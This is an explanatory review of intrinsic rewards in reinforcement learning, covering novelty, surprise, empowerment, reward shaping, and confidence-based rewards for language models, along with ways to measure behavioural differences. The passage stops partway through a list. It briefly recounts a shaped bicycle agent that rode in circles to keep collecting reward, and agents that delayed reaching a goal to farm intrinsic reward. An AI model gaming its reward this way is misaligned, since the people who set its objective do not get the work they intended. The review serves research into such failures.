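# Do different intrinsic rewards make artificial agents behave differently? Theory, simulation and tests

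## Intrinsic rewards and the ways behaviour can differ

An intrinsic reward is a training signal that an artificial agent computes from its own experience, without outside feedback on whether it has succeeded. The signal might depend on how rarely the agent has visited a place or how badly it predicted what happened next. Machine-learning researchers use such rewards to make agents explore and practise when there is no task or when success is too rare to learn from. Neuroscientists and psychologists use many of the same formulas to model curiosity in animals and people. Dozens of intrinsic rewards now exist, and it is not obvious that agents trained on different ones behave differently in ways an observer could notice.

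### Reinforcement learning in brief

Intrinsic rewards are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state (such as a square of a maze, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints) and takes an action. It then enters a new state and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

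Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a transition function p(s′|s,a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Transitions can be random, so the same step on a slippery floor may end in different places.

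A good policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about nine tenths as much if γ = 0.99. Two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors can therefore turn in different directions at the first junction, one towards a small reward nearby and the other towards a large one far away.

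Many algorithms estimate this discounted total separately for each action in each state and call the estimate a Q-value. In the simulations of Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, the agent keeps a model P̂ of the transition probabilities, built from counts of what has happened so far, and solves

Q(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). A high β makes the agent take the best-looking action almost every time, and a β near zero makes it choose almost at random. The reward thus reaches behaviour only by way of the agent's model, the discount factor and the choice rule. A change in any of these can alter what an observer sees while the reward stays the same.

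### What makes a reward intrinsic

A task reward, which many authors call extrinsic, comes from someone who wants a particular result, such as points in a game or closeness to a target. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008) argue that a motive can come from inside the agent and still be extrinsic, using the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. One who works because good marks may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. Only a child who works because they enjoy the problems has an intrinsic motive.

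Their own definition follows the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. A drive towards any kind of surprising situation qualifies, unlike a drive towards food. Aubret and colleagues draw a more practical distinction, defining an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. Most of the intrinsic rewards below fit this distinction because they fade as the agent learns. Empowerment fits it poorly, because it is a fixed property of each state once the agent has an accurate model.

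Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be sharply separated. He points out that every reward signal in an animal arises inside the animal, even when a pat on the head triggers it, so location cannot distinguish the two kinds. He proposes a continuum based on how directly a reward is linked to evolutionary success, from the short, direct link for eating to the long, uncertain one for play.

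For artificial agents the dispute matters little, since the same learning algorithm handles both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Designers commonly use a weighted sum of the two, r = w₁·r_int + w₂·r_ext. Comparisons between intrinsic rewards are clearest when w₂ is zero, because the agents then have no shared task that would make them behave alike.

### The main families

**Novelty** is high for states the agent has rarely visited. Gruaz and colleagues use the reward R(s) = −log p(s), with p(s) = (C(s) + 1/N) / (T + 1), where C(s) counts the visits to s, T counts all visits and N is the number of states. In a world of ten states, after 99 visits in total, a state visited 50 times has a reward of about 0.7 and an unvisited state has a reward of about 6.9.

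**Surprise**, or prediction error, is high when the outcome had a low probability under the agent's model: R(s,a,s′) = −log P̂(s′|s,a). Agents built on neural networks often measure it as the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state. An outcome can be high in novelty and low in surprise, or the reverse. A room at the end of a predictable corridor may be new to the agent but unsurprising. The thousandth roll of a fair die shows a face the agent has seen many times, but its surprise is still log 6, because even the best model gives each face a probability of 1/6.

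This last property causes trouble in practice. Aubret and colleagues describe a "white-noise problem", in which agents in three-dimensional simulations stop and watch random noise because they can never predict the next image.

**Information gain** avoids it in principle by measuring how much an observation changes the model: R = KL(P̂_before ‖ P̂_after). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. After a thousand rolls, one more hardly changes the estimated odds, so the reward is close to zero.

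A related idea is **learning progress**, the rate at which predictions improve. In one version that Oudeyer and Kaplan give, r = E − E′, where E is the error of a prediction and E′ is the error on the same case after the model has learned from it. Another version compares average errors over time within a group of similar situations. Without this grouping, a robot that turned from a leaf fluttering in the wind to a blank wall would get a large reward despite learning nothing, because its errors would drop sharply.

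With **empowerment** the subject changes from what the agent knows to what it can do. The empowerment of a state is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about what happens next:

Emp(s) = max [H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s)],

where the maximum runs over ways of choosing actions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when many next states are possible, and the second is small when the action settles which of them occurs. Four actions that lead reliably to four different places give 2 bits. On ice so slippery that all four have the same random result, empowerment is zero. This is the one-step form. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the general one, which relates a whole sequence of actions to the state at its end.

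Gruaz and colleagues compute what they call "naive" empowerment from the agent's own estimates. Where the agent has not tried any actions, its model predicts the same outcome for every action, so empowerment is zero. An agent trained on this quantity therefore has a reason to avoid unfamiliar places.

**Skill discovery** trains one agent to perform many distinguishable behaviours. The policy receives a randomly drawn label z, called the skill. A second network, the discriminator, learns to infer z from the states the agent reaches. DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") is a widely used method, and a later section describes its training steps. Its reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the true label and p is the chance of drawing that label. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is zero when q is 1/50, which is no better than chance, and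 log 50, or about 3.9, when q is 1.

The last type is **challenge-seeking** rewards, which depend on how hard a task is for the agent or how fast the agent is improving at it. The idea has roots in psychological accounts of competence. Oudeyer and Kaplan let the agent set itself a goal g and measure the distance l(g,t) between the goal and what the agent achieved on its attempt at time t. Their first reward is proportional to this distance, r = C·l(g,t), so it is highest for the goals at which the agent fails worst. Their second is proportional to the improvement since the previous attempt, at time t−θ: r = C·[l(g,t−θ) − l(g,t)].

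These two formulas should make agents behave very differently over time. An impossible goal keeps its full reward forever under the incompetence formula but has none under the progress formula. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study of human adults, describes the same pair in terms of probability, with motivation high either while success is unlikely or while the chance of success is rising.

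### Knowledge, competence and other groupings

The most common classification divides these rewards into knowledge-based and competence-based kinds. A knowledge-based reward depends on how the agent's predictions compare with what happened, while a competence-based reward depends on how its results compare with its goals. Oudeyer and Kaplan expected the two kinds to produce very different behaviour in many cases, because an agent can be good at predicting a situation but poor at changing it.

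The sorting reflects an older disagreement about what intrinsic motivation is for. Barto argues that it exists to build skills for controlling the environment, whereas the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber holds that it serves to improve a predictive model of the world. Barto gives the example of the weather, which people cannot control. Predicting it is useful because they then know when to take an umbrella.

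Authors classify intrinsic rewards differently. Oudeyer and Kaplan put empowerment among the knowledge-based rewards and add a "morphological" class for rewards that depend on relations among signals arriving at the same moment. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) sort 24 rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency, and place empowerment under competency with skill discovery. They present the scheme as a way to organise the rewards and note that some algorithms mix several families.

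Researchers also classify learning progress in different ways. Oudeyer and Kaplan count progress in prediction as knowledge-based, while the robotics review *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* treats learning progress as the defining feature of competence-based methods. Aubret and his co-authors divide the field into knowledge acquisition and skill learning in their 2019 survey, but into surprise, novelty and skill learning in their 2022 survey.

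Researchers do not use even the names of individual rewards consistently. Oudeyer and Kaplan use "predictive novelty" for what most authors now call surprise. Keller and colleagues test four rewards with "empowerment" in their names, but two of them omit the maximisation over ways of choosing actions that defines empowerment. A claim that "empowerment agents" and "novelty agents" behave differently therefore means little unless the formulas are given.

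### When two behaviours count as different

An observer sees states and actions, so any difference has to be found there. The narrowest comparison is between the actions two agents take in the same state with the same past. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) includes a small grid of lava, wall and ice that shows how the rewards can favour different actions at a single step. Information gain is low and empowerment high on solid ground that the agent already predicts well, while the reverse is true on ice that it has not yet learned to predict. Novelty depends only on how often the agent has been in a place.

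Agents can also be compared more broadly by state visitation, the share of its time that an agent spends in each state. Two agents can have the same state visitation even when their actions differ. For example, if one agent circles a ring of rooms clockwise and another circles it anticlockwise, they take opposite actions in every room but spend the same share of their time in each. State visitation also leaves out the order of events. An agent that tours all the rooms ten times has the same visit counts as one that stays ten turns in each room before moving on, although they move through the rooms differently.

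Many studies measure only results. Gruaz and colleagues, for example, score their agents on the fraction of states left unvisited, the error of the learned model and how evenly the agent has spread its visits. If two agents start alike in the same world and their results differ by more than chance, they must have acted differently at some point. But agents can also act differently at every step and still get the same final scores, so a null result on those scores is weak evidence that two rewards produce the same behaviour.

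Time matters too, because most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns. Gruaz and colleagues work out where each formula leads in the long run:

- For novelty, the average reward per step approaches the entropy of the agent's state visitation. That is greatest when visits are equal, so an agent that discounts little ends up spreading its time almost evenly.
- The surprise of an action approaches the true randomness of its outcome, and the agent drifts towards the random parts of the world.
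- Information gain falls to zero everywhere. All actions then look equally good, and the agent chooses among them at random.
- Given enough exploration to make the model accurate, empowerment keeps the agent in the regions where it has most control.

Agents can therefore behave differently during learning but alike afterwards. In a world with no randomness, surprise and information gain both fall to zero once the agent has learned every transition, so a surprise agent and an information-gain agent both end up choosing at random, whatever routes they took. The reverse can happen in a world with one noisy room. Early on, both rewards are high for untried actions and low for familiar, predictable ones, so the two agents may behave much alike. They diverge later, when surprise remains high only in the noisy room.

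Intrinsic rewards with different formulas do not always produce different behaviour. Successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration rewards an agent for reaching states that are easy to reach from its present state and hard to reach from elsewhere. Its formula is quite unlike that of novelty, but Gruaz and colleagues expect it to make agents visit states nearly equally often, as novelty does. Some changes to a reward also provably leave the best policy unchanged, and the next section covers these.

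The same reward can also produce different behaviours. Training involves chance in the agent's choices, the world and the starting values of any neural network, which researchers fix with a number called the seed. Intrinsic rewards can amplify small chance differences. If an agent happens to turn left first, the rooms on the left lose novelty and those on the right keep theirs, so its rewards now differ from those of an agent that turned right. In skill discovery, the formula does not determine which label goes with which behaviour, so skill 7 may be a forward roll in one run and standing still in the next. An observer can therefore learn very little about the rewards from a difference between two single runs.

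### Who needs the answer

To choose between intrinsic rewards, designers need to know whether they lead to different behaviour. In the system that Keller and colleagues built, the intrinsic reward affects the agent's model of the world only through the experience that the agent collects. If two rewards led to the same behaviour there, a designer could use the simpler one. But the 24 rewards they tested were not interchangeable, and none was best across all environments, kinds of observation and types of model.

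Psychologists and neuroscientists have the reverse problem of inferring motives from behaviour. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, put exploratory behaviour at the centre of curiosity research because it lets experimenters infer a state that is otherwise hidden. So far, different experiments have led to different inferences. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments on people in which the successful model used novelty, surprise, information gain, rate of progress or empowerment. They suggest that the motive itself may vary with the experiment, because the best way to explore depends on the environment.

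Some of these experiments may also have been unable to separate the candidate rewards. Where two rewards lead to the same choices, a close fit between one of them and the data is no evidence against the other. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that artificial agents with different intrinsic rewards respond differently to randomness, which makes a partly random environment a promising place to compare people with models.

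## When different rewards must, or cannot, change behaviour

Some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, however different the two formulas look. Agents fully trained on either version then behave alike, except that they may choose differently between equally good actions. Other rewards lead to lasting differences in behaviour, because each favours a particular kind of place even after the agent has learned its environment. The size of these differences depends on which kinds of place the environment contains.

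### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, because every policy's discounted total is multiplied by that number too. Adding a constant b to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent runs forever, since every policy gains b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1−γ). In a task that ends, adding a constant can change which policy is best, because a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to put off finishing.

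These results concern the best policy, which agents seldom follow exactly. Under the e^(βQ) choice rule of Gruaz and colleagues, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, doubling the rewards raises how often an agent takes the better action from 73% to 88%. To compare which rooms attracted each agent, Gruaz and colleagues set β to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the reward, which cancels any difference of scale. Scale also matters when a designer adds an intrinsic reward to a task reward, because it determines how much task reward the agent will give up for intrinsic reward.

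A less obvious harmless change comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Shaping can go badly wrong. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a bicycle-riding agent that earned extra reward for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward again and again without arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this cannot pay if the extra reward has the form

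F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any fixed function of the state, such as closeness to the goal. Over a run that visits states 0, 1, 2 and so on, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

The first step adds γΦ₁ and the second subtracts it, and every later term cancels in the same way. Only −Φ₀ remains, and it depends on where the agent starts, which no action can change. Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ = 0 at A and Φ = 10 at B. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 9. Moving back gives −10, which is discounted to −9, so the total reward for the round trip is 0.

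The shaped agent's Q-values are Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so it doesn't change the actions' ranking or their probabilities under the e^(βQ) rule. An agent that solves its Q-value equation exactly after every step therefore acts identically with and without shaping, from the first step on. An agent that learns its Q-values gradually ends with the same best policy but can behave differently while learning it. For example, Ng, Harada and Russell found that a well-chosen potential made an agent learn faster in a grid world.

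When a run stops after N steps, the sum also contains γ^N·Φ_N, the discounted potential of the final state. The agent can influence where it finishes, so this term can change its behaviour. Grzes (2017) removed the problem by setting the potential to zero at the end of every run.

All this assumes that the agent also has a task reward. If a potential-based reward is the agent's only reward, every policy has the same total reward, −Φ₀, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. So an intrinsic reward that by itself makes an agent permanently prefer one room to another cannot be potential-based.

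### Why most intrinsic rewards fall outside the theorem

The 1999 theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, and later authors extended it to potentials that also depend on the time step. Most intrinsic rewards depend on more than the state and the time step. For example, a room is less novel on the tenth visit than on the first, so the novelty reward for walking through the same door depends on what the agent has done before. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore warns that intrinsic rewards may change which policy is best.

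Forbes and his colleagues noticed that any intrinsic reward nearly fits the shaping formula. Let U_t be the discounted total of the intrinsic rewards from step t to the end of the run. Then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the shaping formula with Φ_t = −U_t. The cancellation fails, however, because this potential depends on what the agent does next. Their first method restores it by giving the intrinsic reward as usual and subtracting it all at the last step. For a reward F_n received at step n of an N-step run, the penalty is F_n/γ^(N−1−n), which equals F_n when discounted back to step n. The intrinsic rewards can still guide the agent during the run, but they add nothing to its total discounted return.

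A broader version, generalized reward matching, allows the penalty to come earlier, for example D steps after each reward. The proofs require that a reward not depend on the agent's later actions. Novelty and prediction error meet this condition, but most versions of empowerment do not, because the value they assign to a state depends partly on future actions.

Forbes and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an intrinsic reward of α/n, where n counts visits to the current square within the run. The intrinsic reward can make it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.02, waiting one step just before the goal reduces the discounted task reward by 0.005, but standing still on a square visited once before adds 0.01, so waiting raises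 the total. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the same delay loses 0.01 and adds only 0.0025, so waiting lowers the total.

The trained agents behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. With the weak intrinsic reward, they reached the goal in about 37 steps whether or not the researchers converted it. With α = 0.02, agents on the plain intrinsic reward took about 60 steps, while those on the one-step matching version with its average subtracted took about 36. At this setting, agents with no intrinsic reward never learned the task, and those on the end-of-run version learned it only if the researchers first subtracted the average intrinsic reward. A proof that the best policy is unchanged therefore does not ensure that an agent will find that policy.

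Long runs make this problem worse. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step run leads to a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The baseline was random network distillation, a novelty-like reward that is high where one network poorly predicts the outputs of a second, random network. Agents that received the whole penalty at the end of the run never scored, and agents penalised one step after each reward scored less than the baseline. A third method faded the intrinsic reward to zero halfway through training, and its scores fell as the reward disappeared.

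The potential form is enough to protect the best policy, but it is not necessary. The best policy is safe as long as the intrinsic reward never lifts a worse action above the best one. If two actions are worth 10 and 4 on the task, an intrinsic bonus of 5 for the second still leaves the first ahead by 10 to 9. Forbes and colleagues used this idea in a method that corrects the intrinsic reward only where it would reverse such a ranking. The version that phased in the correction during training beat the baseline over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). In practice, the method relies on estimated values, so it can fail to protect the best policy when those estimates are wrong.

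In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, for example on the number of different states it has visited. They treat the history as part of the state, so the theorem covers changing rewards again, but it now guarantees that the best way of learning is preserved instead of the best final policy. For ordinary agents, they also require that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually level off. From then on, γΦ − Φ is the same small negative number whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect the choice between actions.

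When agents share a task, intrinsic rewards in a protected form can change how they learn but not which policies are best. Agents without a task have no common set of best policies.

### Where each reward leads once the world is known

Gruaz and colleagues derive the long-run tendencies described earlier by replacing the agent's estimates with the true probabilities. For novelty, the average reward per step approaches −Σ P(s) log P(s), where P(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. This average reaches its maximum, log N, when the agent spends equal time in each of the N states.

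An agent that spends a share P(s) of its time in a state returns to that state every 1/P(s) steps on average. If it divides its time equally among four rooms, it returns to each room every 4 steps on average. If it spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the average return times are 1.4, 10, 10 and 10 steps, with a mean of 7.9. Any uneven split raises this mean, so a novelty agent that looks far ahead, and therefore visits rooms evenly, also keeps rooms from going unvisited for long.

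The expected surprise of an action approaches the entropy of its outcome, −Σ P(s′|s,a) log P(s′|s,a). This entropy is zero if the outcome is fully predictable, but an action with a random outcome remains surprising however often the agent takes it.

Information gain fades even where outcomes are random. After n tries of an action that works like a fair coin, one more result shifts the estimated probability by about 1/(2n), and the information gain is about 1/(2n²). This is 0.005 after 10 tries and 0.000008 after 250. All the information gain after that adds up to about 0.002, whereas surprise gives about 0.69 on every try. With nothing left to learn, the agent chooses its actions at random, but this doesn't make it visit every state equally often. In a world where many one-way doors lead into a single room, random choices take it there far more often than elsewhere.

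As the agent's model improves, its estimate of a state's empowerment approaches the true value, and the reward does not fade. The agent therefore settles where it has the most control, if it has explored enough to learn how the world works.

### Three places compared

To see what these limits imply for behaviour, suppose an agent has visited each of ten places 1,000 times and has an accurate model of them. In every round it picks a place, presses one of four buttons there and leaves by the exit that opens. One place is a coin room, where every button tosses a fair coin to choose between the same two exits. Another is a hub, where each button always opens its own exit. The other eight are dead ends, where all four buttons open the same exit.

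| Place | Novelty | Surprise | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin room | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0 | 0 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Dead end | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the coin room, the exit is uncertain, and knowing which button the agent pressed does not reduce that uncertainty, so empowerment is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0. In the hub, the uncertainty over the four exits is ln 4 nats (2 bits), and knowing the button removes all of it, so empowerment is ln 4 nats.

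Suppose each agent considers only the current round and chooses among the coin room, the hub and one dead end, with β = 1. Since e^(ln 2) = 2 and e⁰ = 1, the surprise agent picks the coin room half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The empowerment agent picks the hub two thirds of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. With β = 5, the surprise agent picks the coin room 94% of the time and the empowerment agent picks the hub 99.8% of the time. The novelty and information-gain agents pick each place a third of the time at any β.

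The four rewards thus produce at most three patterns of choice: preferring the coin room, preferring the hub, and having no preference. These patterns can be harder to tell apart when the rooms are connected and agents look ahead. If one of the hub's exits led to the coin room, a surprise agent with γ = 0.9 could earn a reward of ln 2 one step later, so it would value the hub at about 0.62.

Without the coin room and the hub, only eight dead ends remain. Surprise, information gain and empowerment are then zero everywhere, and novelty is the same everywhere. The rewards still differ from one another, but each is the same in every place, so every agent picks each place an eighth of the time. Agents would also have no preference in a world made entirely of coin rooms, since surprise would be ln 2 in all of them.

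An observer with a long record might still recognise the novelty agent. If it happens to visit one place 1,100 times and each of the others 1,000 times, the novelty of that place falls ln 1.1 below that of the others, and with β = 1 the agent picks it about 9% less often than each of them. This correction, which the other three agents lack, keeps its visit counts closer together than chance alone would.

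Adding a more interesting room does not always help tell rewards apart. Suppose we put back a hub with faulty doors, where each button opens its own exit nine times out of ten and one of the other three exits otherwise. The hub has a surprise of 0.43 and an empowerment of 0.95. Surprise and empowerment agents both prefer it to a dead end, so this preference cannot show which reward an agent has. To distinguish the two, a world needs randomness in one place and control in another. The simulations of Gruaz and colleagues, covered in a later section, use worlds with both.

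Some rewards produce the same preferences even when the environment has a coin room and a hub. The maximum occupancy principle, another reward in the study by Gruaz and colleagues, adds −log π(a|s) to surprise, where π(a|s) is the agent's probability of choosing action a in state s. The agent therefore also earns reward for varying its actions. If every place has four buttons, pressing them equally often adds ln 4 everywhere, so the order of preference is the same as for surprise. If a dead end had only one button, an agent with this reward would rank it below the hub, while a surprise agent would still rank the two equally.

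### Language models trained on their own confidence

The question of equivalence has come up again for language models. A language model writes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it draws each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. When researchers train such models on mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer. Some replace it with a signal computed from the model's own outputs, which requires no answer key. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compare three such signals for an answer y to a question x:

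- Self-certainty is the average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π), where π is the model's distribution for the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- Token-level entropy, used as a reward, is minus the average entropy of π over the answer.
- Trajectory-level entropy, despite its name, is (1/|y|) log π(y|x), the average log-probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote.

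All three rewards are high when the model is confident. Zhang and colleagues argue that they are "partially equivalent" because training on any of them lowers the policy's entropy, making the model's choices more predictable. For token-level entropy, this is true almost by definition, because the expected reward is the negative of the policy entropy.

The other two proofs approximate the change in entropy over one small training step as minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its score. Entropy therefore falls when training raises the scores of tokens that are already likely. Gradient ascent on self-certainty changes a token's score in proportion to π − 1/V, where π is the token's probability and V is the vocabulary size, so scores rise for tokens with above-average probability and fall for the rest. For trajectory-level entropy, the reward is itself a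 log-probability, so training favours likely answers by construction.

The proofs for self-certainty and trajectory-level entropy assume that the model has a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, but real language models share their weights across contexts. The proofs also establish only the direction of change, which is weaker than full equivalence. For example, a model that always answers 7 and a model that always answers 12 both have zero entropy, and the proofs don't determine which one training will produce.

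The signals also don't always rank distributions in the same order. With a vocabulary of three tokens, compare the distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.499, 0.499, 0.002). Token-level entropy ranks the first higher because its entropy is lower, 0.64 against 0.71. Self-certainty ranks the second higher, 1.44 against 0.51, because KL(U ‖ π) grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero, and the second distribution gives its third token almost none.

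Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the open model Qwen on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model generated eight answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Policy entropy fell steadily under all three signals. In most of the base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, accuracy tended to rise early, often within the first 20 steps, and then fall, sometimes below its starting level. A model already trained heavily on mathematics kept its gains, while an instruction-tuned model got worse almost from the start.

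The early gains came largely from better formatting. On a test of 500 problems, one model's answers in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3 in the first 20 steps, while the number of correct answers, regardless of format, barely changed, from 291 to 289. After 40 steps, the paper's breakdown adds up to 261 correct answers, although its text gives 235. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" also became rarer, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models reconsidered their reasoning less. In one of the smaller models trained on self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps.

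Training followed a similar course with all three signals but ended at very different scores. One 4-billion-parameter model started at 59% on the 500-problem test. After 80 steps it scored 52% with self-certainty, 58% with trajectory-level entropy and 79% with token-level entropy. On a much smaller set of competition problems, token-level entropy came last, with 31% against 39% and 54% for the other two signals. In another model, training collapsed by step 20 with trajectory-level entropy and by step 40 with token-level entropy, but ran to step 80 with self-certainty. The results include only one figure per setting and no spread over seeds, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Even so, the results do not support treating the signals as interchangeable.

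Zhang and colleagues left a related signal, majority vote, for future work. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that this too pushes the model towards a single answer. The resemblance is looser, though, because two differently worded solutions with the same final answer earn the same reward. Majority vote therefore puts no direct pressure on how the model reaches its answer, while token-level entropy discourages variety in every word. The proofs do not cover newer signals either, such as the one in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026).

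In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such signals should not be called curiosity. They say a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and tries to improve those predictions. A model, they argue, can be unsure of its own wording for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world. Their objection is to the name, so it leaves open whether the signals change behaviour.

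The Curiosity-Driven Exploration method gives a bonus based on an answer's perplexity, e^(−L), where L is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Trajectory-level entropy uses L itself as the reward. If the bonus rises with perplexity, the two methods rank any set of answers in opposite orders, even though both rewards are computed from L.

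## How differences in behaviour are measured and tested

To tell whether two intrinsic rewards make agents behave differently, researchers need to measure how far apart the agents' behaviour is and know how large that distance can get by chance.

Comparing reward formulas directly rarely works. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that ordinary distances treat a reward and its shaped version as different, although both lead to the same best policy. EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison) removes any shaping from both rewards and then computes √(1−ρ)/√2, where ρ is the correlation between what remains. The result is 0 if one reward is a shaped or rescaled copy of the other and 1 if they are exact opposites. But EPIC needs a fixed reward for each transition, and most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns. Researchers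 therefore usually train agents on each reward and compare their behaviour.

### Measures of behaviour

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of places an agent has visited at least once. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They counted distinct observations as well as positions, because many positions in a large empty room look the same to the agent. Coverage doesn't measure how often an agent visits each place, and it can't distinguish between agents that have all visited every place. In three of the four worlds, a skill-discovery agent had the highest position coverage, but maps of its visits showed that it concentrated on corners and other small areas.

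An agent's state visitation distribution gives the fraction of time it spends in each state. A common distance between two such distributions is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the fractions for each state. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for agents that never visit the same state. Total variation ignores how far apart the states are. If three agents stay in rooms 1, 2 and 4 of a corridor, each is at distance 1 from the others. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the layout. It is the smallest average distance that one agent's visits would have to move to match the other's, so the agent in room 1 is at distance 1 from the agent in room 2 and distance 3 from the agent in room 4.

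*How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) compares policies by the Wasserstein distance between their visits to state–action pairs, with later visits counting for less. Including actions separates the agents that circle a ring of rooms in opposite directions, which state visits alone cannot do. If the rewards of two state–action pairs never differ by more than L times the distance between the pairs, the expected discounted returns of two policies differ by at most L·W/(1−γ), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the policies and γ is the discount factor. Two policies with similar returns can still be far apart by this measure.

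A single distribution describes a fixed policy, but an agent with an intrinsic reward keeps changing its policy. Nkhumise and colleagues treat training as a path through a series of policies. They add up the distances between successive policies and divide the total by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. If the total is 3 and the direct distance is 0.5, the ratio is 6. Two agents can end with the same policy and still have very different ratios.

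Researchers can also compare the probabilities with which agents choose each action in the same states. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between runs of one algorithm this way, averaging over the states that the runs visit. To compare agents with two different rewards, researchers should sample states visited by both sets of agents. If an agent's choices depend on its past, both agents should also be given the same past. The average divergence can be small even when the agents' behaviour differs greatly. For example, two agents that choose differently only at one fork in a corridor may spend most of their time in different wings of a building.

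The randomness of the agents' choices also affects how much their behaviour differs. A theorem by Hussing and colleagues implies that if two agents use the e^(βQ) choice rule with the same β, and their Q-values in a state differ by at most δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices is at most 2βδ. If β is low enough, the choices are so random that any two agents behave almost identically, whatever their rewards.

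Policy entropy directly measures how random an agent's choice of actions is. Kayal and colleagues average −Σ p log p over the agent's steps, where p is the probability of each of seven actions, so the maximum is ln 7, or about 1.95. Entropy cannot distinguish an agent that always turns left from one that always turns right, because both have an entropy of 0. It is also a poor test for an agent whose intrinsic reward is policy entropy, as in one of the four methods that Kayal and colleagues compared, because a high value may only confirm that training worked.

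Statistics of whole trajectories can capture the order of events. Examples are the length of a stay in one room, the time between return visits and the number of steps before the agent first finds a goal. The length of a stay distinguishes an agent that keeps touring the rooms from one that lingers in each, even when their visit counts are equal. Because there are many such statistics and some will differ by chance, researchers should choose which ones to compare before seeing the results.

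A classifier can learn the differences from examples instead. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a procedure for any two sets of data. Applied to two intrinsic rewards, it has five steps:

1. Label each trajectory with the reward of the agent that produced it.
2. Shuffle the trajectories and set some aside for testing.
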